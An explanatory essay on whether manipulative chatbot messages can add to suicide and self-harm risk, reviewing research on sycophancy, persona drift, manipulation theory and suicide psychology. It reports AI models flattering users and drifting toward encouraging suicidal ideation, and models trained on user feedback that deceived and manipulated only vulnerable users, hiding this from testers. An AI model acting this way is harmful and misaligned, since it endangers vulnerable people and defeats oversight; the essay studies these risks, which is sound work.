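# Emotionally manipulative AI messages and self-harm, and why awareness of manipulation may not protect

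## The question and the background it needs

Emotionally manipulative AI messages are texts from a chatbot or other AI system that play on a person's feelings in ways that bypass or weaken their reasoning. The most serious worry about them concerns suicide and self-harm, which is deliberate injury to oneself with or without intent to die. Someone may design a system to manipulate people, or the behaviour may emerge from training without anyone wanting it. Many people already turn to chatbots in their worst moments. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, that up to one in eight US adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support. Chatbots answer at any hour, adapt to the person, and seem private and free of judgement.

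Can an AI's messages push a person toward self-harm, and does it help the person to know that the messages are manipulative? "Push" here means adding to the risk, because suicide has several causes and no message acts alone. Knowing about the manipulation may not protect a person, since someone can understand exactly why a bully chose certain words and still be hurt by them. Common sense suggests that it should help, because a sales trick loses force once the buyer spots it.

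Anyone in the United States who is struggling or in crisis can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Find A Helpline, an online directory, lists crisis services in other countries.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes a probability for each possible next token based on its context, which is the conversation so far plus any instructions from the company that provides the chatbot. It picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The model does not look up approved answers, and the same message can get different replies.

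A model trained only to predict text will continue any text in any voice, so developers train it further to play one character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage, called post-training, as teaching the model to play an "AI Assistant" that is helpful, honest and harmless. Developers do this with example conversations, human ratings and written principles. A distressed user of a mainstream chatbot is therefore talking to a character that usually behaves well.

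### Why chatbots tend to agree

Part of post-training relies on human preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of reply raters prefer, and then adjust the chatbot toward high-scoring replies. If raters tend to prefer replies that side with the user, the reward model scores such replies higher and the chatbot learns to give more of them. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user whether or not this is warranted.

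Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described). In an idealised version of the training, the probability of a reply y to a message x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

where π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward score, and β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting reply, and that β is 1. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. A model that used to agree with a mistaken user one time in five would now do so two times in five. A model that almost never agreed before would barely move.

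Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, built a user's mistake into each, and generated 64 replies per question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the best-scoring reply from a larger pool made sycophancy more frequent, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer, so training on human approval does not always increase flattery. The questions were also trivia-style, where a rater can at least check the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour whichever reply feels more supportive. That preference is presumably stronger when the user is writing about pain, though their experiment did not test this.

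Agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people talk to a chatbot while trying to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "three even numbers". After each guess, the chatbot offered another sequence. Of the people who got random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who got the chatbot's default behaviour. The default behaviour also inflated people's confidence about as much as deliberate flattery did. Even a user who isn't vain can become more certain without learning anything new, because the chatbot picks examples that fit the guess and the user counts each one as fresh evidence.

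In that account, the error depends entirely on a false assumption about where the examples come from, so a user who knew the truth and discounted the examples accordingly would avoid it. Awareness is most promising in a case like this, and a number puzzle is about the easiest place for it to work. But users may not want to discount what a chatbot tells them. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, summarised by Batista and Griffiths, people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and were more willing to use such a chatbot again.

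### Companions, memory and long conversations

Companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, are chatbots that companies offer as friends, partners or characters for ongoing personal conversation. Technically, they differ little from other chatbots. The company or the user writes a description of the character, which goes into the context before the conversation, and the model predicts what that character would write. The model typically retains nothing between conversations, so the product provides long-term memory by saving notes or past exchanges as text and adding them to the context later.

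Memory makes a large difference to the user, since the character can now ask how last night's argument ended. Clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside told Frances (*Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, 2025) that chatbots can feel like real relationships, especially over time. Memory can also bring back what the person had left behind, because a despairing message from Tuesday night may be part of the text that the model continues on Thursday.

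Over a long conversation, a model can also drift from the company's instructions. These sit at the start, and every new message makes them a smaller part of the text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on this effect, including work by Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the model's attention to its instructions decays. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that they tested LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, so the eight-round figure is not a reliable guide to current products. Sycophancy may compound the drift, because each agreeable reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next one.

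Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activations, and found that these varied mainly along a line from Assistant-like roles (consultant, evaluator) to figures such as ghosts and bards. A model's position on that line shows how far it is still playing the Assistant. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal ideation. Holding the activations within their normal range mitigated this, which is decent evidence that the drift contributed to the failure. However, this was a single constructed conversation with a model well behind today's best. It seems likely to hold more generally that the conversations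 that most need a steady Assistant are among those that move the model away from that role.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) provides newer and much broader evidence from a test of 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with adolescents aged 13 to 17. When the simulated teenager pushed back on an answer, failures to keep proper limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10–12 percentage points in more than 80% of the chatbots, unless the chatbot had been given instructions that the user was a teenager. These failures did not concern self-harm, but ordinary arguing by a teenager who disliked an answer was enough to produce them. Most safety tests would miss this effect because they stop after one or a few turns, whereas psychological harm often accumulates, as *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) points out.

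### Suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts

Suicidal ideation, which means thinking about or wishing for one's own death, is far more common than attempting suicide. The newest US figures come from SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency for mental health and substance use, which surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025 about the preceding year.

| In the past year | Adults (18 and over) | Adolescents (12–17) |
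|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 13.9 million (5.3%) | 2.6 million (10.3%) |
| Made a suicide plan | 4.9 million (1.8%) | 1.3 million (5.1%) |
| Attempted suicide | 2.3 million (0.9%) | 738,000 (2.9%) |

About six adults reported serious thoughts of suicide for every one who reported an attempt. Self-harm without any attempt to die is a separate behaviour. Among adolescents, 11.2% reported it and another 5.6% did not want to answer.

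Deaths are rarer still. The CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports 48,824 suicides in the US in 2024. The WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* estimates 727,000 worldwide in 2021, 73% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Only 86 of the 183 countries in that estimate keep death records good enough to use directly, and under-reporting is likely.

Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts all declined among US adolescents between 2021 and 2025, the years in which chatbots came into mass use, so there is no general rise in adolescent suicidality to attribute to chatbots. Chatbots could still have harmed a small group of heavy users without a noticeable effect on the national average.

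### How suicidal states change

Suicidal states rise and fall, often within hours. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. For 42 days, participants used a phone app to rate their desire and their intent to die from 0 to 10, sometimes hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average, and most participants' most common answer on both scales was zero. Intent also faded faster than desire. A person's current intent helped to predict later intent for two to three hours, while current desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours.

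Suicidal ideation also fluctuates in adolescents. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents*, Großmann, Lühr and colleagues (2026) questioned 51 psychiatric inpatients seven times a day for a week and found that 42% of the variation in suicidal ideation came from changes within individuals over time. On average, ratings were higher in the evening than in the morning, but patients differed widely, and some hardly varied at all.

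Most people in such a state are also ambivalent, wanting both to die and to live, either at the same time or switching quickly between the two. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, cite a survey in which 94% of suicidal people had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* reviews research in which 85.4% of 888 people who had attempted suicide had felt ambivalent about it. These accounts come from people who survived, and those who died may have differed.

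When a crisis is short and the person is torn about whether to act, chance events can affect what happens. Teismann and colleagues mention that a ringing phone, a cat scratching at the door or a stranger who starts to talk can interrupt the crisis. A chatbot's reply can also arrive during the crisis, at an hour when few friends or therapists are awake, and it could push the person toward self-harm or away from it.

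### Why individual risk is so hard to predict

Clinicians have tried for about 50 years to predict who will attempt suicide, and machine learning has not solved the problem. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. They judged the algorithms too inaccurate for screening and no better than older questionnaires.

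Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare. Suppose a tool flags people who will die by suicide at ten times the rate at which it flags everyone else, slightly better than the averages Spittal and colleagues found. In a general population where one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags would do so. Such a tool's warnings are right much more often when the outcome is common. Among patients who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 16% return for the same reason within a year, and two thirds of the warnings about a return would be right. The users of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users are much closer to the general population. Some people also give no warning. In one study that Teismann and colleagues cite, 17% of those who attempted suicide had reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand.

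Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that if experts cannot foresee the suicide of their own patient, nobody should claim with confidence that a chatbot caused one. That caution is sound for a single death known mainly through a chat log. It does not settle whether chatbots contribute to suicide in general, because researchers can detect a cause across a group without being able to identify it in each person. Doctors cannot say which smoker will develop lung cancer, but they know that smoking causes it. The Techdirt article accepts that some exchanges with a chatbot could make matters worse for a person already in crisis. Finding out how often they do is harder than it was for tobacco, because suicidal thoughts can come and go within an afternoon and no ethical experiment could assign people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them.

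## What makes a message manipulative, and whether manipulation must be hidden

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, including whether it must be hidden. That last question matters a great deal for self-harm, because a person who sees through a message may still be manipulated by it if manipulation can be open, but has by definition escaped manipulation if it must be hidden.

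### Manipulation and its neighbours

A mostly Google DeepMind team proposed definitions for AI in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). They use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and they divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. An AI's output is manipulative, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

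1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to degrade the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

All three conditions concern what the output is likely to do, so nobody has to establish the model's intent. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, build on this work but describe manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing a person's capacity to reason, which makes intention part of the definition again. They also separate manipulation from coercion and nudging. To see the differences, suppose that Ana wants her brother to go to the dentist.

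| Influence | How it works | What Ana might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and arguments that the person can examine and reject | Explain what untreated decay does to a tooth |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning | Sulk until he feels too guilty to refuse |
| Deception (a special case of manipulation) | Deliberately causes a false belief | Tell him, falsely, that the dentist is about to retire |
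| Coercion | Leaves no acceptable alternative | Threaten to throw him out when he has nowhere else to live |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options but leaves them all open | Book an appointment that he can cancel |

Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

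An appeal to emotion is not always manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, updated March 2026) says that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs are not obviously manipulative, even for someone who already knows the facts. A woman who tells her suicidal brother that she would grieve for him is appealing to his feelings, but what she says is true and bears directly on his decision. He may have believed that nobody would care. An emotional appeal starts to look manipulative when the feeling is out of proportion to the facts or keeps the person from considering them.

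El-Sayed and colleagues also use a distinction from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. Some manipulation *bypasses* reason by working outside the person's awareness. Other manipulation *counters* reason by stirring up emotions or desires that the person is conscious of but that conflict with their considered judgement. Someone can therefore notice the feeling, disagree with it and still have to contend with it.

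### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the damage to a person's autonomy and ability to reason, whatever the person does next. *Outcome harm* is the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of both, in which an AI manipulates a person into believing that they have no friends, and the person self-harms.

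Either kind of harm can occur without the other. A manipulative message may change nothing. Rational persuasion does no process harm on this account, but accurate, well-argued advice about diet may still lead someone into an eating disorder.

The distinction exposes a gap in the usual safety rules. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that AI companies mostly govern outcomes, for instance by prohibiting content that may encourage self-harm. A chatbot could spend weeks convincing a lonely user that nobody else understands them. If it never mentioned self-harm, a filter that checks for encouragement of self-harm would not flag it. Conversely, a chatbot that openly approves of a user's plan to self-harm may be using no manipulative technique, but its reply is still dangerous.

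Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the two separately, counting manipulative cues in the model's messages as a proxy for process harm and tracking changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. In their experiments, the number of cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They kept the stakes low for ethical reasons, so evidence about self-harm has to come from elsewhere.

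### Does manipulation end when the target notices it?

The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that "manipulation is hidden influence". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a manipulator influences people in a way that those people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This view fits the experience of finding out later that someone manipulated you. It also explains what is wrong with manipulation, since people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't know about.

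The usual counterexample is a guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty. She cancels the trip. If Janice sees exactly what Mike is doing and why, and cancels anyway, has he manipulated her?

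On the hidden-influence view, Janice's father has not manipulated her. Once she knows what he is up to, his pressure is one more fact for her to consider. If she could not resist it, he coerced her; if she could have resisted but didn't, she made her own choice, perhaps for a bad reason. Klenk calls this the demarcation dilemma and admits that it has force. Anyone who thinks manipulation can be open has to explain how it differs from both coercion and an ordinary free choice.

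But the dilemma leaves out a common case, in which people give in to pressure they could have resisted while still thinking they shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will, and Robert Noggle uses it to explain open manipulation. His 2025 "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influencing people by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or more guilt than the situation warrants, or a choice against one's own better judgement. Janice makes the second kind of mistake if she cancels while still believing she ought to go, but she makes neither if she calmly decides that her parents' peace of mind is worth more to her than the trip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unsettled whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

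Klenk himself argues that manipulation is *careless* influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. Mike repeats himself because it works. If he would have repeated himself even if his words gave Janice no reason to stay at home, he was manipulating her, whether or not she noticed.

Klenk has other objections to the hidden-influence view that don't rest on intuitions about Janice. If influence stops being manipulation once it is exposed, then whether Mike manipulated his daughter depends on how observant she is, even though he behaves the same way in either case. The view also suggests that people who could have spotted the trick had a duty to do so, which puts part of the blame on the victim. Governments that accept it may be tempted to educate the public and leave the manipulators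 alone. Defenders could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. That would cover a manipulator who tries to hide his influence and fails, but it wouldn't cover Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything.

Klenk is right that the ordinary concept covers open manipulation. Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are standard examples, and they are hard for their targets to miss. Some AI researchers link manipulation to covertness without requiring it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in cases such as guilt trips. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as *often* covert, and as most dangerous when the target does not fully realise how or why their judgement is changing.

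None of this shows that awareness fails to protect people. Klenk also describes an online marketer, Zaire, who understands targeted advertising perfectly but begins to doubt her decision not to have children after seeing one baby advert after another. Her story is plausible but invented, so it can show only that influence may be open and still count as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would stop calling a message manipulative once its target understood it, but that wouldn't make the message harmless. Their view assumes that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, and only experiments can show when that is true.

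Those experiments also need to specify what the person is aware of. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change them. A user of a companion chatbot may know that it is a program, that the company profits from long conversations and that language models tend to agree with people, and still not notice that a particular comforting reply is an example of that tendency. Asking users whether they noticed isn't reliable because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

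### Four meanings of "designed to manipulate"

Calling a chatbot "designed to manipulate" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. A chat log could contain the same alarming reply in all four cases.

**A person uses AI to write or send harmful messages.** The person has the intention, and the AI is a tool. The best evidence would be the instructions the person gave the model and records of who sent the messages to whom. Akbulut and colleagues have shown that a model can be used this way. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with study participants. In one condition, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they didn't specify tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of the study, reports that the model was most manipulative when the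 researchers explicitly told it to be.

The conversations covered public policy, investments and health questions such as which dietary supplement to choose, and King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study therefore shows that a malicious person could get manipulative text from a model. Only evidence from actual cases can show whether harassers or online coercion groups have used AI to push anyone toward self-harm.

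**A company optimises its product for engagement.** It builds or tunes the chatbot so that people stay longer or come back more often. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has a category for the result, "engagement and behavioural manipulation", which covers outputs that steer users toward prolonged, repeated or unintended interaction. Relevant evidence would include the measures the company used to train or test the product, its internal discussions, and what it did after learning that a feature hurt people.

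A company that pursues engagement may be responsible for manipulation even though it almost certainly does not want its users to self-harm. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only that someone aims to get people to do what they want and is reckless about the means. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for the intention behind an AI system: its designers, the product or service itself, the user, or its foreseeable effects.

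**A model can produce such messages without anyone intending it.** Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and may imitate it, for instance when playing a character. Training on human approval, clicks or viewing time can also reward manipulation when it increases those measures. The sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues analysed arises in a similar way.

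Williams and Carroll (2024) deliberately produced the effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on feedback from simulated users, equivalent to thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A safety tester who resembled the other 98% would therefore not have seen the manipulation.

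Williams and Carroll could attribute the behaviour to the feedback because they controlled the training. For a commercial chatbot, similar evidence would come from comparing the model before and after a stage of training, or from a second training run with a different reward. A conversation in which neither the user nor the company, in its instructions, asked for manipulation is weaker evidence, but it makes deliberate misuse by the user less likely. The company still chose what to reward, so it may have been careless even if nobody intended the manipulation.

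**A model pursuing a goal of its own** is the hardest case to establish. Carroll and colleagues would say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They state that this definition makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. One of the tests they review, by Hal Ashton, draws on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit.

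A chat log alone usually can't show whether a model is planning to influence the user or just repeating learned patterns. Carroll and colleagues note that a language model's picture of the world is implicit and hard to access, though researchers may be able to read some of it from the model's internal workings. Researchers can also change the situation and see how the model responds. Planning becomes a better explanation if the model switches tactics whenever the old ones stop influencing the user, while imitation or habit is more likely if it keeps producing the same dark messages after they stop having any effect. Even the targeting that Williams and Carroll found is ambiguous, since a model could have learned to respond differently to signs of vulnerability without planning anything.

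Anyone who claims that a model *wanted* a user to self-harm would have to identify a goal that self-harm advances and show that the model was acting on it. If the supposed goal is to keep a conversation going, the user's death would defeat it, although the user's continuing misery might serve it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a man tells a friend that all his colleagues despise him, and the friend sincerely but wrongly agrees. The agreement may hurt, but most people would not call it manipulation. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses Noggle's earlier theory as the leading example of an approach that focuses on the influencer's intention. On such an approach, the friend's sincerity is a strong reason not to call the agreement manipulative.

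It is much less clear what honesty would mean for a chatbot that gives the same answer. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a distinction by Murray Shanahan and others between sincerely stating a misconception, lying with malicious intent, and asserting something false without premeditation or ill will. Only lying is deception, and a sycophantic reply seems closest to the third category.

Klenk's criterion does better here because it depends on whether the influence has any connection to reasons. Suppose testers give the chatbot the same facts twice, once from a user who thinks his colleagues despise him and once from a user who thinks they admire him, and it agrees with both. Its agreement then has nothing to do with the facts, whereas a single wrong answer would just be a mistake. Klenk's definition also requires a manipulator with an aim, which a chatbot may not have, so the carelessness may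 be the developer's. Either way, the user mistakes the reply for independent support for his belief.

Fiction raises the opposite problem, because definitions of manipulation tend to include too much of it. Carroll and colleagues discuss an earlier definition of manipulation by AI that could wrongly include a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Someone who asks for a sad story wants it to make them sad and knows how such stories work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats playing on the emotions in drama as a plausible case of manipulation that is not wrong. The request removes most of the worry about process harm, but a story that romanticises self-harm could still cause outcome harm to a reader in crisis who asked for it.

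Companion characters fall somewhere between a friend and a fictional character. Suppose a user asks for a devoted partner, and the character acts wounded every time she wants to log off. She knows it is a character, so on the hidden-influence view there may be nothing to object to. On Noggle's view, there is something to object to if she feels guilty and stays. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems are incapable of emotions, and if so, her guilt is a response to an injury that never happened. Her request for a role-play covers what happens inside the story, but whether she goes to bed, calls a friend or hurts herself is a decision about her own life. Staying in role is a weak defence for lines that put pressure on that decision.

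## How another's words can feed suicidal thinking

To explain how a manipulative message could contribute to someone's death, we need to understand how suicidal thinking begins and why a minority of people act on it. The three psychological theories that lead current research all treat thinking about suicide and attempting it as separate processes with separate causes. Klonsky and May (2015), in *The Three-Step Theory (3ST)*, argue that older theories, which stressed pain, isolation or hopelessness, did not explain why most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Because the processes are separate, a message might deepen someone's suicidal thinking without making an attempt more likely, or lead a person to act on thoughts they have had for years.

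### Joiner's interpersonal theory

The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005 that the desire for suicide comes from two feelings occurring together. *Perceived burdensomeness* is the belief that one is a burden on others, and *thwarted belongingness* is the feeling of being alone and not belonging anywhere. According to Joiner, someone with both will not make a serious attempt without a third element, the *capability* for suicide, which means a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* describes how people are thought to acquire this capability through painful or frightening experiences, such as childhood maltreatment or earlier self-harm, which gradually accustom them to fear and pain.

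Chu, Buchman-Schmitt and colleagues (2017) pooled 122 samples in *The interpersonal theory of suicide*. As the theory predicts, people who felt both burdensome and alone reported more suicidal ideation, and those who also had the capability for suicide reported more past attempts. But the effects were modest, and other combinations of the same variables fit the data about as well. This is awkward for Joiner's theory, because the particular combination is what distinguishes it from a list of risk factors.

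The evidence linking suicidal thoughts to feeling like a burden is stronger than the evidence for low belonging. In *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues (2024) reviewed 51 studies of the theory in adolescents, and many of them linked burdensomeness, but not low belonging, to suicidal thoughts. In one, 78 young people answered daily questions for four weeks after leaving psychiatric care. Feeling like a burden on one day was associated with suicidal thoughts on the next, while feeling alone was not. But in another study, of 8,972 adolescents, low belonging with parents predicted suicidal thoughts a year later and burdensomeness did not.

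Hjelmeland and Knizek (2019), in *The emperor's new clothes?*, reject the theory. They argue that it is close to untestable because it does not specify how strong the two feelings must be or how long they must coincide. They also doubt that anyone can have both at once, because someone who thinks nobody cares about them would have no one to be a burden to. This objection is weak, because burdensomeness and low belonging had a correlation of 0.58 in Klonsky and May's survey, which means that people who report one tend to report the other.

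Hjelmeland and Knizek's main complaint is that Joiner treats these feelings as the suicidal person's misperceptions and leaves out how other people behave. They cite research on young men who died by suicide after their fathers had, for years, openly demanded more of them than they could achieve. They also describe gay people whose families and congregations cast them out, and benefit claimants whom officials treated as a cost. The messages these people received were real, and Hjelmeland and Knizek are surely right that what others say to a person can be part of the cause. Joiner's emphasis on perception is still useful in practice, because many suicidal people do misjudge how others see them, and someone can correct a misjudgement.

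### O'Connor's motivational-volitional model

Rory O'Connor's integrated motivational-volitional model, first published in 2011, puts feeling trapped at the centre. O'Connor and Kirtley (2018), in *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*, set out its three phases:

1. **Background.** Vulnerabilities such as poverty, early adversity or the belief that others expect perfection meet a stressful event.
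2. **Motivation.** The person feels defeated or humiliated, then trapped, and begins to think of suicide as a way out. The trap may be a situation or the person's own thoughts and feelings.
3. **Volition.** Other factors affect whether the person acts on those thoughts. They include access to means, impulsivity, past attempts, and exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour.

Other factors strengthen or weaken each link. Brooding makes a defeated person more likely to feel trapped. Feeling like a burden or lacking support makes a trapped person more likely to consider suicide, while reasons for living and achievable hopes make this less likely.

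In a study that O'Connor and Kirtley review, feeling trapped and having attempted suicide before were the only independent predictors of who would return to hospital for self-harm within four years, after accounting for depression and hopelessness. In another, people with bipolar disorder who felt defeated were more likely to have suicidal thoughts four months later, and feeling trapped accounted for the link. Evidence also supports treating suicide attempts separately from suicidal thoughts. Among 4,772 adolescents, psychiatric disorder and exposure to someone else's self-harm most clearly distinguished those who had attempted suicide from those who had only thought about it.

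Other results fit the model badly. One study that followed people for a year found that defeat predicted suicidal ideation but entrapment did not, and a study of prisoners found the same at a single point in time. O'Connor and Kirtley suggest that small samples or poor measures may explain these results. They may be right, but a model with this many moderating factors can accommodate nearly any disappointing result. The more basic problem, which they acknowledge, is that few studies follow people over time, even though the model describes a sequence. *Testing the integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour among Danish adolescents* recently reported data on psychiatric patients that match the predicted pathway, but the patients were questioned only once, so the data can't show that defeat came before entrapment. The link from entrapment to ideation was also the weakest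 in the pathway.

### Klonsky and May's three-step theory

Klonsky and May proposed a simpler theory, in which the first step is pain, usually psychological, combined with hopelessness about it ever improving. The pain can come from any source. Daily pain is in effect a punishment for living, but people who expect things to improve will work toward that. People who feel hopeless but aren't in pain have little reason to think of dying.

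The second step depends on *connectedness*, which includes ties to other people, a job, a project or a role. Suicidal ideation stays moderate as long as connectedness outweighs pain. Klonsky and May's example is a parent who is in pain and hopeless but still invested in their children. If pain exceeds connectedness, ideation becomes strong. The third step is the capacity to attempt suicide. Klonsky and May broaden Joiner's version of this capacity to include inborn traits, such as sensitivity to pain, and practical matters, such as access to means.

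A study of 910 US adults recruited online tested the theory. Current suicidal ideation correlated somewhat more strongly with pain (0.55) and hopelessness (0.57) than with burdensomeness (0.48) and low belonging (0.45). Connectedness made the most difference among people who scored high on both pain and hopelessness, as the theory predicts. All three kinds of capacity helped identify people who had attempted suicide, even after accounting for how much they had thought about it.

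This was a single survey taken at one time, and suicidal thinking may itself make the future look hopeless. Tsai, Lari and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Three-Step Theory (3ST) of Suicide in a Prospective Study*, followed 190 psychiatric inpatients, and the results broadly supported the theory. Pain and hopelessness accounted for much of the variation in suicidal desire at the start of the study, even after controlling for depression. However, only 102 patients remained three months after discharge, and Klonsky was one of the researchers, so more independent tests would help. The theory may also be too broad to test well, because it is hard to imagine a suicide that would contradict it if any suffering can count as pain and any attachment as connectedness.

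Much of the worry about chatbots concerns teenagers, but none of the three theories is well established for them. Kirshenbaum and colleagues found 73 studies of the theories in adolescents. Few tested a whole theory, and support for the parts was mixed. Still, all three theories include some form of suffering, some form of disconnection and some reason why a person moves from thought to action. These shared elements make the theories relevant to messages.

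### What words can change

Words can plausibly affect four of the states in these theories. Each has a counterweight, and other people's words can supply part of it.

| State | Its place in the theories | What counteracts it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling like a burden | Joiner: half of suicidal desire. O'Connor: makes a trapped person likelier to consider suicide | Being valued and needed; practical help where the burden is real |
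| Feeling alone | Joiner: the other half of suicidal desire. Klonsky and May: removes protection against strong ideation | Contact with people; a role, job or project that matters to the person |
| Feeling trapped or hopeless | O'Connor: leads from defeat to ideation. Klonsky and May: turns pain into ideation | Help with the underlying problem; a future the person can actually reach |
| Sensing that others approve of suicide | O'Connor: less negative attitudes make suicide seem more of an option | Accounts of people who coped; a safety plan made in advance |

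The right-hand column mostly follows from the theories, and the evidence for it is uneven. For instance, O'Connor and Kirtley called safety planning promising but knew of no proven treatment for entrapment.

Encouragement differs from the other three because it can affect the last step, from suicidal thoughts to an attempt. Someone who has felt alone and trapped for years may have held back partly because they assumed everyone they knew would be horrified. Approval removes that obstacle without adding any pain. Words can do little to change inborn pain tolerance, a history of abuse or most practical factors. They can, however, convey information about methods, which is why guidelines for journalists advise leaving it out.

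### The letter to Martin Luther King

All this makes it plausible that words can add to the risk. Evidence on whether they have done so between humans has to come from history, the courts and epidemiology.

In November 1964, weeks before Martin Luther King Jr. was due to accept the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI sent him an anonymous letter and a tape made from recordings of bugged hotel rooms. The writer posed as a disillusioned Black American, threatened to expose King's private life and set a deadline. King and his advisers understood the letter as a demand that he take his own life, but its wording is vague, and others have read it as a demand that he leave public life. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry in the 1970s, traced the letter to the FBI, where a copy had turned up in the files of William Sullivan, the head of domestic intelligence.

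Coretta Scott King opened the package in early January 1965, after the deadline had passed. King and his closest colleagues listened to the tape, read the letter and soon suspected the FBI. King was badly shaken even though they had recognised the disguise, the likely sender and the purpose. He told a friend that the Bureau was out to break him, but he did not do what the letter demanded. That month he began the voting rights campaign in Selma, and he led the movement until his assassination in 1968.

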